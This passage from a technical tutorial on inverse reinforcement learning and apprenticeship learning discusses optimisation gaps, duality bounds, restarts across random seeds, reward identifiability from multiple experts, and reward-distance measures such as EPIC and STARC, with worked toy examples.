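Ho and colleagues tested IM-REINFORCE against LPAL, the linear program that finds the global optimum, on grids of 64 by 64 states. For each trial they generated random costs, computed an optimal policy and recorded demonstrations from it. IM-REINFORCE, LPAL and behavioural cloning (supervised learning of the expert's action in each state) then learned from varying amounts of this data. IM-REINFORCE's policies performed at least 98% as well as LPAL's, and it needed about as many demonstrations as LPAL.

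IM-REINFORCE was also faster on large grids. With 65,536 states, it consistently took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took 10 minutes on average and varied widely between experts.

The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. The policies were tabular, with separate parameters for each state, and Ho and colleagues computed the gradients exactly by value iteration, a standard planning method that needs the transition probabilities. With a tabular policy and a wide enough range of starting states, gradient dominance rules out suboptimal local optima under a fixed cost, so a local method should do best in this setting. A neural network shares its weights between states and usually learns from noisy gradients. Training a network with sampled gradients on the same grids would be more informative, and LPAL could still compute the optimum there.

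The 98% is also hard to translate into an optimisation gap. It compares performance under the true cost, whereas both methods minimise the worst case over the class. LPAL breaks ties arbitrarily, so a local method could match it under the true cost and still have a larger apprenticeship gap. A ratio also depends on where zero is set. In the left-right problem, the trap has a reward of 0.8 and the optimum has a reward of 1, a ratio of 80%. Adding 9 to both rewards would raise the ratio for the same trap to 98%. Comparing the two apprenticeship gaps directly would have avoided both problems.

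Small instances may also lack the suboptimal local optima of large ones. If the left-right learner makes only one move, and receives a payoff of 1 with probability $p$ and 0.8 otherwise, its expected payoff is $0.8+0.2p$, which has no local optimum other than the global one at $p=1$. Adding the second move creates a suboptimal local optimum.

Reviewers had pressed for comparisons of this kind. In their published ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) reviews of the submitted paper, they asked whether the objective was convex and complained that the experiments compared only the two proposed algorithms with each other. The published paper includes the LPAL test and a comparison with Levine and Koltun's method.

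That second comparison used a continuous world where an agent moves around a plane and costs rise and fall smoothly with its position. No exact solver was available, so Ho and colleagues measured excess cost, the learner's true expected cost minus the expert's. IM-TRPO consistently reached zero excess cost, whether the expert was globally or only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun's method did equally well but, unlike IM-TRPO, needed the derivatives of the environment's dynamics.

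In another test, the agent had to catch or avoid moving coloured targets, which it detected with 5, 10 or 20 sensors, giving the policy between 27 and 102 inputs. IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly in all three cases, while IM-REINFORCE, with the same objective, improved much more slowly. So a large gap partway through training may only mean that the optimiser is slow.

The last test used a driving simulator with three human driving styles. The policy received 610 sensor readings, while Levine and Koltun's method had the full state and a model of the environment.

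| Style | Measure | Human | Levine and Koltun | IM-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Average speed (km/h) | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| Evasive | Average speed (km/h) | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| Tailgating | Average speed (km/h) | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| Tailgating | Time behind other cars (s) | 99.5 | 111.0 | 71.4 |

Ho and colleagues describe IM-TRPO's driving as quantitatively similar to the demonstrations. That seems generous for the evasive style, where it drove 26% slower than the human. The slower driving could be due to a local optimum, the limited sensors or the choice of basis costs. We can't tell which from the experiment without a global optimum to compare with.

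### Bounding the gap by duality

A bound on the optimisation gap doesn't require solving the whole problem. Take any weights $w$ on the basis costs, nonnegative and summing to one, and let $J_w(\pi)$ be a policy's expected cost under the weighted cost $c_w$. As before, a policy's gap under $c_w$ can't exceed its largest gap on a basis cost, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)\;\ge\;J_w(\pi)-J_w(\pi_E)\;\ge\;\min_{\pi'}J_w(\pi')-J_w(\pi_E).$$

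The right-hand side is the same for every $\pi$, so no policy can have an apprenticeship gap smaller than this value. This bound is the objective of LPAL's dual program, and the best weights make it equal to the optimum. Other weights give a valid but weaker bound.

In the two-state problem with the expert who always moves, the expert's costs are 2/3 for time in A and 1 for moves. A learner that leaves A with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays in B spends 2/3 of its time in A and has a moving cost of 1/3. Its gaps are 0 and $-2/3$, so its apprenticeship gap is 0. The table shows what can be proved about this learner with different weights.

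| Weights on time in A and on moves | Lowest achievable cost | Expert's cost | Lower bound on the best gap | Learner's distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 2/3 | −1/6 | at most 1/6 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 5/6 | −1/3 | at most 1/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | at most 1 |

The optimum is $-1/6$, so the weights (1, 0) give the exact distance. Each row requires solving one ordinary planning problem with a known cost, which is usually much easier than solving the full linear program.

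The first weights to try are those of the cost that makes the learner look worst. They work here, but they can fail even when the learner is optimal. With the coin-tossing expert, whose costs are 3/4 and 1/4, a learner that leaves A with probability 1/3 and then stays in B has an optimal gap of zero. A gradient method oscillates around this solution, and the worst cost alternates between time in A and moves. Either cost alone gives a bound of $-1/4$, while equal weights give $1/2-1/2=0$, which proves that the learner is optimal. Since the two slopes are equal and opposite, the learner spends about half its steps under each cost, so averaging the weights over those steps gives roughly equal weights. This is not guaranteed for a neural-network policy, but any weights give a valid bound, so one can try several and keep the best bound.

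As with LPAL, errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in the expert's estimated costs can change the result by up to $2\varepsilon$. These errors have no effect if all the weight is on the learner's worst basis cost, because the expert's cost then cancels. In the first row of the table, the distance is the learner's time in A minus the lowest possible time, $2/3-1/2$.

If the class allows weights of either sign and any length up to 1, the best gap can't be negative, so the remaining mismatch between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations is an upper limit on the optimisation gap.

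### When the planner is wrong

The duality bound requires the true minimum of $J_w$. A planner that stops at a local optimum returns a cost that is too high. Using that cost raises the supposed lower bound and makes the learner look closer to optimal than it is.

In the left-right problem, suppose the expert always goes right and the class contains only the true cost, which is the negative of the payoff. A learner that always goes left has a gap of 0.2. The lowest achievable cost is $-1$, which is also the expert's cost, so the bound is 0 and the learner is at most 0.2 from optimal. If the planner also gets stuck at "always left", it returns a lowest cost of $-0.8$. The bound is then wrongly computed as $-0.8+1=0.2$, and the learner appears to be optimal. The planner and the learner are likely to get stuck in the same place when they use the same kind of network and the same training method.

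Sometimes a lower bound is visibly wrong because it exceeds the learner's gap. In the two-state problem with weights (1, 0), a planner that returns "always stay" gives a supposed lower bound of $1-2/3=1/3$, but the learner's gap is already 0. A bound that passes this check may still be wrong, as the left-right example shows.

A safer method uses state values $u$ instead of the planner's policy. If $u$ satisfies the dual program's constraint that no action has a negative extra cost, the average of $u$ over starting states is a lower bound on cost. The values don't have to be optimal, so it doesn't matter how the planner found them. If they violate the constraint by at most $\eta$, subtracting $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ from every value makes them satisfy it.

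Suppose a value network gives 0.55 for A and 0.05 for B in the two-state problem, again with weights (1, 0). Used directly, these values give a bound of $0.55-0.667=-0.117$, which would put the learner within 0.117 of the optimum, but the true distance is 0.167. The values violate the condition by 0.025 both for moving from A and for staying in B. With $\gamma=0.5$, the correction is 0.05. Subtracting it from both values gives 0.5 and 0, and the correct bound of $-1/6$.

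The correction grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a violation of 0.01 lowers the bound by 1, the full range of the costs in this example. Computing the correction also requires checking every state and action. A computer can do this on a grid, but in a continuous problem random checks may miss the largest violation.

Kamoutsi and colleagues evaluate their solutions with a similar measure, the saddle-point residual. It is the amount by which the opponent in their min-max problem could raise the objective by changing its choice, plus the amount by which the learner could lower it by changing its own. For the learner and the uncorrected values above, the residual is 1/6, because the calculation automatically includes the correction for $u$.

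With features in place of states, the optimisation gap is at most the residual plus the approximation error from the features. In the earlier example whose only value feature was a constant, neither player can improve once the learner puts all its probability on staying in B, so the residual is zero, but the extracted policy can still be 1/2 above the optimum. A small residual shows that the algorithm has solved the reduced problem, which may be a poor approximation of the original.

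### A guarantee for every local optimum

We can sometimes bound the loss without knowing which local optimum training will find. Scherrer and Geist (2018) prove such a bound in *Policy Search* for reinforcement learning with a known reward. They wanted to explain why local search works well in practice, including on Tetris, where a natural gradient method had beaten approximate dynamic programming.

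Their policy class has to be convex. If it contains two policies, it must also contain every policy that averages their action probabilities state by state. Call a policy an $\varepsilon$-local optimum if moving a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards any other policy in the class raises the training score by at most about $\varepsilon\alpha$. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of starting states in training and $\pi_*$ the best policy of all, inside the class or out. Then

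$$J(\pi_*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\max_s\frac{\mu_{\pi_*}(s)}{\nu(s)}\;\Big(\frac{\mathcal E}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon\Big),$$

where $\mu_{\pi_*}(s)$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in state $s$. Both scores on the left use the starting states that matter in the end, which may differ from $\nu$.

The number $\mathcal E$ measures how limited the policy class is. One could start from any policy in the class and switch to the best action in every state for one step. The class may not contain a policy that makes all these switches, and $\mathcal E$ is the largest average loss this can cause. It is zero if the class contains every deterministic policy. Every exact local optimum is then global, provided every state has a positive starting probability in training.

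The proof resembles the one for gradient dominance, with $\mathcal E$ added because the best one-step improvement may lie outside the class.

The left-right learner with a single $p$ shows how loose the bound can be. Its class is convex, since averaging two values of $p$ gives another allowed value. If training always begins at the start, the best policy visits "after a right", a state with zero starting probability, so the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. If 10% of training runs begin in that state, the ratio is 10. The problem has two moves and no discounting, so the factors of $1-\gamma$ drop out. $\mathcal E$ is about 0.47, because one $p$ can't favour right in one state and left in another. The bound is therefore 4.7, although no payoff exceeds 1 and the loss at the trap is 0.2.

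After training, one can tighten this bound by replacing $\mathcal E$ with the one-step improvement available at the learned policy. At $p=0$ this improvement is 0.1, so the bound falls to 1, still five times the true loss.

At a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the formula multiplies $\mathcal E$ by at least 10,000. Scherrer and Geist leave open whether the dependence on $\gamma$ could be improved. They show that a slightly different condition on the policy would remove one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but they don't know an efficient algorithm for finding a policy that meets it.

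The theorem is more useful for choosing where to start training. The ideal $\nu$ is the distribution of states that the best policy visits, which makes the ratio 1. Nobody knows that distribution in advance, but the inequality also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi_*$, and in apprenticeship learning the natural choice is the expert. If a simulator can start from recorded states, training can begin in states drawn from the demonstrations, with earlier steps weighted more heavily to reflect the discount. The ratio relative to the expert is then 1, up to sampling error.

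Approximate dynamic programming can't always do this. Scherrer and Geist compare their result with the guarantee for direct policy iteration, which repeatedly fits a policy to the best one-step improvement. The ratio in that guarantee has to account for states that any policy might visit. If the first state has $N$ actions leading to $N$ different states, the ratio grows with $N$ for every choice of $\nu$.

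Applying the theorem to imitation also requires a cost function. For a learner at a local optimum of the apprenticeship gap, one can fix the worst-case cost function and apply the theorem to it, as in the argument for gradient dominance. The theorem can also give an upper limit on the planner's error in a duality bound, but this is useful only if the limit is small enough.

The theorem generally doesn't cover neural-network policies. Averaging the action probabilities of two networks usually gives a policy that no network of the same size can represent exactly, so the class of policies isn't convex. A zero gradient in the weights then shows only that no small change in the weights helps. There may still be better policies nearby, but small changes in the weights can't move the network towards them.

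### Restarting from many initial points

Restarting works with any learner and requires no theory. If two runs on the same problem reach different values of the same objective, the worse run is not at the global optimum, and its optimisation gap is at least the difference between the two values. For example, if a left-right learner reaches 0.8 in one run and 1 in another, the first run's gap is at least 0.2. The duality bound gives an upper limit on the gap, so the two methods together can bracket it.

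Adversarial imitation results vary between runs, by an amount that depends heavily on the settings. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) trained policies on simplified Atari games with 16 random seeds per setting. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, including the network's initial weights. They compared Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) with DAIL, in which a language model helped search for a better way to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the expert. The standard deviations below are four times the standard errors they report.

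| Method | Game | Discriminator regularisation | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Space Invaders | Entropy bonus | 0.81 | below 0.02 |
| GAIL | Space Invaders | Gradient penalty | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| GAIL | Space Invaders | Weight decay | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DAIL | Asterix | Weight decay | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| DAIL | Asterix | Entropy bonus | 0.12 | 0.04 |

With weight decay, GAIL's results on Space Invaders varied by as much as their mean, so a single run would be almost no guide to how well the method works. The last row is more worrying because the runs agreed closely but performed poorly. All 16 DAIL runs must have scored far below the expert, although the same method beat the expert under a different setting. The entropy bonus changes what the discriminator optimises, so these runs may have found good solutions to an unhelpful objective rather than getting stuck in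 a local optimum.

Chirra and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Some adversarial methods give mostly negative rewards, so the learner has an incentive on every seed to limit its losses by ending the game early. They think this is why two of the methods they tested did badly on these games.

Hyperparameters can matter more than seeds. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports that 90% of the configurations tried on a simulated humanoid robot scored 0.14 or less, while the top 1% scored at least 0.98. Rerunning one of the poor configurations with new seeds might never have revealed that a much better policy existed.

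A few agreeing runs are weak evidence that their shared solution is the global optimum. If a share $q$ of starting points leads to a better solution, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. With 95% confidence, three agreeing runs rule out only better solutions reached from more than 63% of starting points. This threshold falls to 45% with five runs and 17% with 16. Ruling out a better solution reached from 1% of starting points takes about 300 runs.

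Training with only a few random seeds can miss worse outcomes, as two recent papers show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fits several variants of adversarial IRL (AIRL), which extracts a reward from the discriminator, to the choices of 52 people. One variant, Episode-AIRL, ranked the person's actual choice first 70.4% of the time with each of two seeds and 65.2% with a third. The first two seeds alone would have shown perfect agreement on this measure. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained agents to play a tabletop game by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward only for goals. Two of five randomly initialised runs collapsed into scoring against themselves. If the true collapse rate is 40%, a set of three runs would include no collapses 22% of the time.

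It also matters whether the seeds change the training run or only the evaluation. Sohm and colleagues report a small spread for GAIL, 0.116 goals per episode with a standard deviation of 0.008, but they evaluated one trained policy three times. The standard deviation therefore reflects chance in the games and doesn't show whether another training run would have reached a different solution. The policy played poorly and drifted passively towards the centre of the board, even though the training losses looked stable.

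These calculations also apply only to the starting points that a method actually uses. Neural-network policies often begin by giving every action roughly the same probability, so their starts may be very similar. Suppose a learner goes right with the same probability $p$ at every move. Five rights in a row pay 1, a left on the first move pays 0.5, and everything else pays nothing. The expected payoff is

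$$J(p)=p^5+0.5(1-p).$$

The slope is negative below $p=0.56$, so a learner that starts between 0.45 and 0.55 ends at $p=0$ with a payoff of 0.5, half the maximum. A thousand restarts in that range would all give this result. If the starting value were uniform between 0 and 1, about 44% of runs would find the better solution. Restarts are more informative when they begin from deliberately different policies, such as an imitation of the expert, a random policy and the solution to a simpler version of the task.

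Disagreement between runs doesn't always come from local optima. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that AIRL's alternating updates to the discriminator and the policy may fail to converge, or may settle at a saddle point that isn't optimal. Two runs may also differ only because one needs more training time, which continuing the worse run can sometimes reveal.

Small samples make such differences hard to judge. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs per task on a set of Atari games gave false positives more than half the time. They recommend dropping the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This average is sensible for comparing algorithms but wrong for detecting local optima, because it leaves out the best run, which may be the only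 evidence that the others are stuck.

The runs also have to be comparable. In GAIL, each run trains its own discriminator, so a lower loss may only mean that its discriminator is weaker. It is fairer to hold all the final policies fixed and train a new discriminator against each one in the same way. The comparison is much simpler with a list of basis costs, because each policy's apprenticeship gap can be computed directly from its average costs.

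Even runs that reach the same objective value can return different rewards. In the study of human choices, each of three SC-AIRL variants predicted people's choices with accuracies within half a percentage point across three seeds. But the SC-AIRL rewards from two of the seeds had a correlation of only 0.80, barely higher than their correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 with the rewards from a different version of AIRL, which predicted the choices far worse as measured by likelihood.

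## Checking the learned reward itself

A solver can provably reach the global optimum of its objective and still return the wrong reward. The exact margin solver did this on the 16 by 16 grid, where its reward had a cosine similarity of only 0.85 with the true reward. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere or learn what the expert cares about.

### Different rewards with the same behaviour

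In the two-state problem, suppose the agent can press a green button to go to B or a red button to go to A from either state. In addition to the entropy bonus, the expert earns 4 for each step in B and nothing in A. With $\gamma=0.5$, the expert presses green 88% of the time.

A second agent's reward doesn't depend on where it is. It gets 2 for pressing green and 0 for pressing red, and it also presses green 88% of the time. The two agents produce data with the same distribution, so no estimator that uses only this data can tell their rewards apart, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out.

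Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a given policy. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then makes $\pi$ optimal and $v$ its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

With $v=0$ in both states, this gives $-0.13$ for green and $-2.13$ for red, which is the button reward minus a constant. With $v(A)=4.25$ and $v(B)=8.25$, it gives the true reward. Because $v$ can be chosen freely in each state, even perfect knowledge of the policy on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions leaves 256 of the reward's 1,280 numbers undetermined.

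One of these freedoms is adding the same number to every reward, which never changes which policy is best. A constant reward also fits any expert when there is no entropy bonus, as it did for the exact solvers, but with the bonus it predicts an agent that presses buttons at random, which this expert clearly doesn't do.

Another source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

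$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence where it starts, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that any other additive change will alter the optimal policies for some reward and some environment.

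If we shape the true reward with $\Phi=v$, where $v$ holds the true values, the shaped reward is $-0.13$ for landing in B and $-2.13$ for landing in A. In the original environment only the green button leads to B, so rewarding landing in B is equivalent to rewarding pressing green. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change $S'$-redistribution. It changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same.

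The change is harmless only while the transitions stay the same. Suppose someone swaps the wires so that green now leads to A. An agent rewarded for landing in B switches to the red button, as the expert would, and earns 1.76 per step in normalised true reward. An agent rewarded for pressing green keeps pressing it and earns 0.24, less than the 1 it would earn by pressing buttons at random.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results to continuous states and actions. With fixed dynamics, the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes at state-action pairs that the expert has no chance of reaching. Zhang and colleagues say their algorithm provably identifies the true reward, but their theorem concerns the likelihood. All the rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula have the same likelihood, so a proof that training reaches the highest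 likelihood doesn't show that it finds the true reward unless the form of the network excludes the others.

### Learning from a second expert or environment

Suppose a second expert has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.8. It presses green 96% of the time if the reward is 4 for being in B, and 88% of the time, like the first expert, if the reward is 2 for pressing green. Watching the second expert is therefore enough to tell which reward the experts have.

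More generally, let the reward be $d$ for pressing green plus $D$ for being in B. The log-odds of pressing green are then $d+\gamma D$. For the two experts, this gives $d+0.5D=2$ and $d+0.8D=3.2$, so $D=4$ and $d=0$.

Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or transitions differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that a computer can run. For $m$ states and actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

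$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2m-1,$$

where $P^i_a$ is the transition matrix for action $a$ in expert $i$'s environment. The button problem needs a rank of 3. It has that rank when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and also when they are equal but one expert has swapped wires.

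Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems, each with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed the test. A 100-state grid also passed when one expert's moves were random 40% of the time and the other's 20%. The same grid passed when the experts differed only in their discount factors.

A problem can pass the test and still give a very inaccurate reward. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, we find $D$ by dividing the difference in log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.02 in that difference changes $D$ by 2. With 0.5 and 0.8, the same error changes $D$ by only 0.07.

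The test always fails if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a bonus for rainy days adds the same amount to every policy's score, so no number of experts will reveal it. Rolland and colleagues found this in a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity varies by itself. With 400 states, the matrix needed a rank of 799 but had only 552. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment), the experts' behaviour identified the reward exactly.

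However, a reward can be good enough for a new environment without being identified. The rainy-day bonus does no harm as long as the agent can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed experts works in a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. The investment model met this condition for a third environment with much more volatile productivity. On a 400-state windy grid, observing experts under four different wind patterns was enough to learn a reward that works under any other pattern.

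*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 result of this kind as requiring linearly independent transition matrices across environments. That condition can't be enough for every new environment, because any two different wind patterns satisfy it, yet two experts were not enough on the windy grid.

In games, each player's best action depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore aims only for a reward that produces nearly the same best responses as the true one. Even finding such a reward can be impossible when the learner sees just one pair of policies.

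### Optimisation, sampling and model error

Three kinds of error can remain even when the experts' behaviour would identify the reward. Optimisation error comes from stopping short of the best objective value. Sampling error comes from a limited number of demonstrations. Model error comes from wrong assumptions, such as a reward class that leaves out the true reward, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the expert chooses.

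For an apprentice with a cost class of weighted averages, the errors add up much as they do for MWAL:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_E)\;\le\;g^*+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{samp}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $g^*$ is the best achievable apprenticeship gap and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimisation gap, which duality can bound. The sampling error $\varepsilon_{\text{samp}}$ is the largest error in the expert's estimated feature expectations, where the features are the basis costs. The model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest difference over all states and actions between the true cost and the closest cost in the class.

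Hoeffding's inequality, the concentration bound behind the trajectory counts for LPAL, limits the sampling error. For $n$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $N$ independent demonstrations and confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{samp}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 10 features and 95% confidence, $\ln(2n/\delta)$ is $\ln 400$, or about 5.99.

| Demonstrations | Largest error in any feature expectation | Contribution to the bound |
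|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

With 100 demonstrations, an optimisation gap of 0.01 is not worth closing, because sampling contributes up to 35 times as much. With 10,000 demonstrations, the same gap is more than a quarter of the sampling term, so a better solver might be worthwhile. However, Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound. With 100 demonstrations, the standard error of each feature is at most 0.05, so a gap of 0.1 would probably be worth reducing even though it is below the Hoeffding bound of 0.17.

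More data and better solvers don't reduce model error. Suppose that in the button problem we take the experts' discount factors to be 0.6 and 0.9 when they are actually 0.5 and 0.8. The equations become $d+0.6D=2$ and $d+0.9D=3.2$, so $D=4$ and $d=-0.4$. This reward reproduces both experts' behavior perfectly and is unique up to a constant, but it wrongly implies that the experts dislike the green button.

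Yao and colleagues show that when the discount factors are wrong, either a unique reward fits the experts but may be false, or no reward fits. The second outcome is more helpful because it exposes the mistake. In their experiments with more than two experts, a reward fit only for a small set of discount factors. A third expert would also expose the mistake in the button problem, unless our guess for its discount factor was also 0.1 too high.

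### Training a policy on the learned reward

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and score that policy under the true reward. The policy's regret is the difference between its score and the best possible one. Calculating regret requires the true reward, which is usually available only in benchmarks, so elsewhere people have to judge the policy's behaviour.

The test can reject a correct reward if training gets stuck. For example, the left-right learner can train on the true payoffs and still end with a regret of 0.2.

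The test can also accept a wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

Retraining in a changed environment can catch such errors. Closing off A exposes the wrong ranking, and swapping the wires exposes the button reward. But the candidate rewards must lead to different behaviour in the new environment. If it meets Rolland and colleagues' condition for transfer, every reward that fits the experts will pass the test. Each new environment also requires another full training run, which can get stuck in a local optimum too.

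### Measuring the distance between rewards

If the true reward is known, one can compare it with the learned reward directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do this because doubling a reward changes its values without changing how it ranks policies. A reward with very small values is also numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

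Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

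STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) also removes $S'$-redistribution, and for this it needs the transition probabilities. One version picks any fixed policy $\pi$ and replaces each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

It then scales both results to length 1 and measures the distance between them. In the button problem, let $\pi$ press buttons at random. With the original wiring, both the true reward and the button reward become 1 for green and $-1$ for red. After the swap, the button reward stays the same, but the true reward becomes $-1$ for green and 1 for red. The table compares the two rewards, with the STARC distance halved so that it runs from 0 to 1.

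| Distance | Transitions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STARC | Original wiring | 0 |
| STARC | Swapped wiring | 1 |
| EPIC | Every combination of state, button and next state, equally likely | 0.71 |
| EPIC | Original wiring only | 0 |

All four results are correct, but they are answers to different questions. The two rewards rank policies identically with the original wiring and in opposite orders after the swap. A distance of 0 on data from the original environment therefore doesn't show that a reward will transfer.

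*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the STARC distance between unrelated rewards as about 0.5. Under the straight-line distance, perpendicular vectors are 0.71 apart, so it helps to check which scale a paper uses.

EPIC comes with a bound on regret:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

The constant $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. If the transitions come only from the original wiring, no finite $K$ works for the swapped version. The bound is loose even where it applies. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=1$, rewards of typical size 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 160, while total discounted rewards between $-100$ and 100 can differ by at most 200.

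The EPIC bound covers only optimal policies, which gradient methods may not reach. Skalse and colleagues' bound for STARC covers any switch to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward. They also prove a lower bound, so a large STARC distance means that some such switch would lose a lot of true reward. EPIC has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could have one for every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

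The distances also differ in what is needed to compute them. EPIC evaluates the learned reward on transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions so far from its training data. Its distance, DARD, uses the dynamics to stay closer to possible transitions but has no regret bound. The STARC version above needs value functions, which are hard to estimate in large problems. Skalse and colleagues report that STARC can track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC and DARD, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the improvement marginal.

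A small distance doesn't always go with good performance. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC distance predicted how well training went, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relationship. It took rewards from four methods that revise a reward over several rounds and measured their distance from each benchmark's own reward, using 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was $-0.08$ on ten robot-arm tasks and $+0.08$ on simulated locomotion, though it reached $\pm0.4$ on individual tasks.

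One possible reason is that a competent policy rarely visits the states where a bad reward would mislead an agent. Another is that agents can learn the same task from very different rewards, some of which may be easier to learn from than the benchmark's own. A large distance is therefore a reason to examine a reward more closely, but not enough to reject it.

The right measure depends on what the reward is for. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures from weak to strong. The weakest checks only whether the learned reward leads to equally good actions, the next compares the full action probabilities, and the strongest compares the reward values. With the original wiring, the button reward would score perfectly on the first two measures and fail the third.

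When there is no true reward to compare with, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they all used the same demonstrations, because they could all be biased toward the same wrong reward. For instance, several methods biased toward action-based rewards could all return the button reward.

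### Keeping several rewards

The learner can keep every reward that fits the demonstrations instead of choosing one. One can then search that set, such as the convex set from Kim and colleagues, for the reward under which a proposed policy does worst. But this doesn't show which rewards in the set are more plausible.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, gives every reward a probability. It starts with a prior $P(r)$ and updates it with the demonstrations $\mathcal D$:

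$$P(r\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;P(\mathcal D\mid r)\,P(r).$$

Suppose the true reward and the button reward each start with probability 1/2. Both predict the same behaviour with the original wiring, so demonstrations with that wiring don't change these probabilities, however many there are. After the wires are swapped, the expert presses red with probability 0.88 under the true reward and 0.12 under the button reward. One red press then raises the probability of the true reward to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

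The probabilities also help before anyone has seen the expert with the swapped wiring. The average of the two rewards gives 2 for being in B and 1 for pressing green. With the wiring swapped, pressing red leads to B, which is worth 2 one step later, or 1 after discounting. Pressing green is worth 1 immediately. So the agent is indifferent between the buttons, which is reasonable given that the demonstrations don't show which reward is right. If the method returned only the button reward, the agent would press green 88% of the time.

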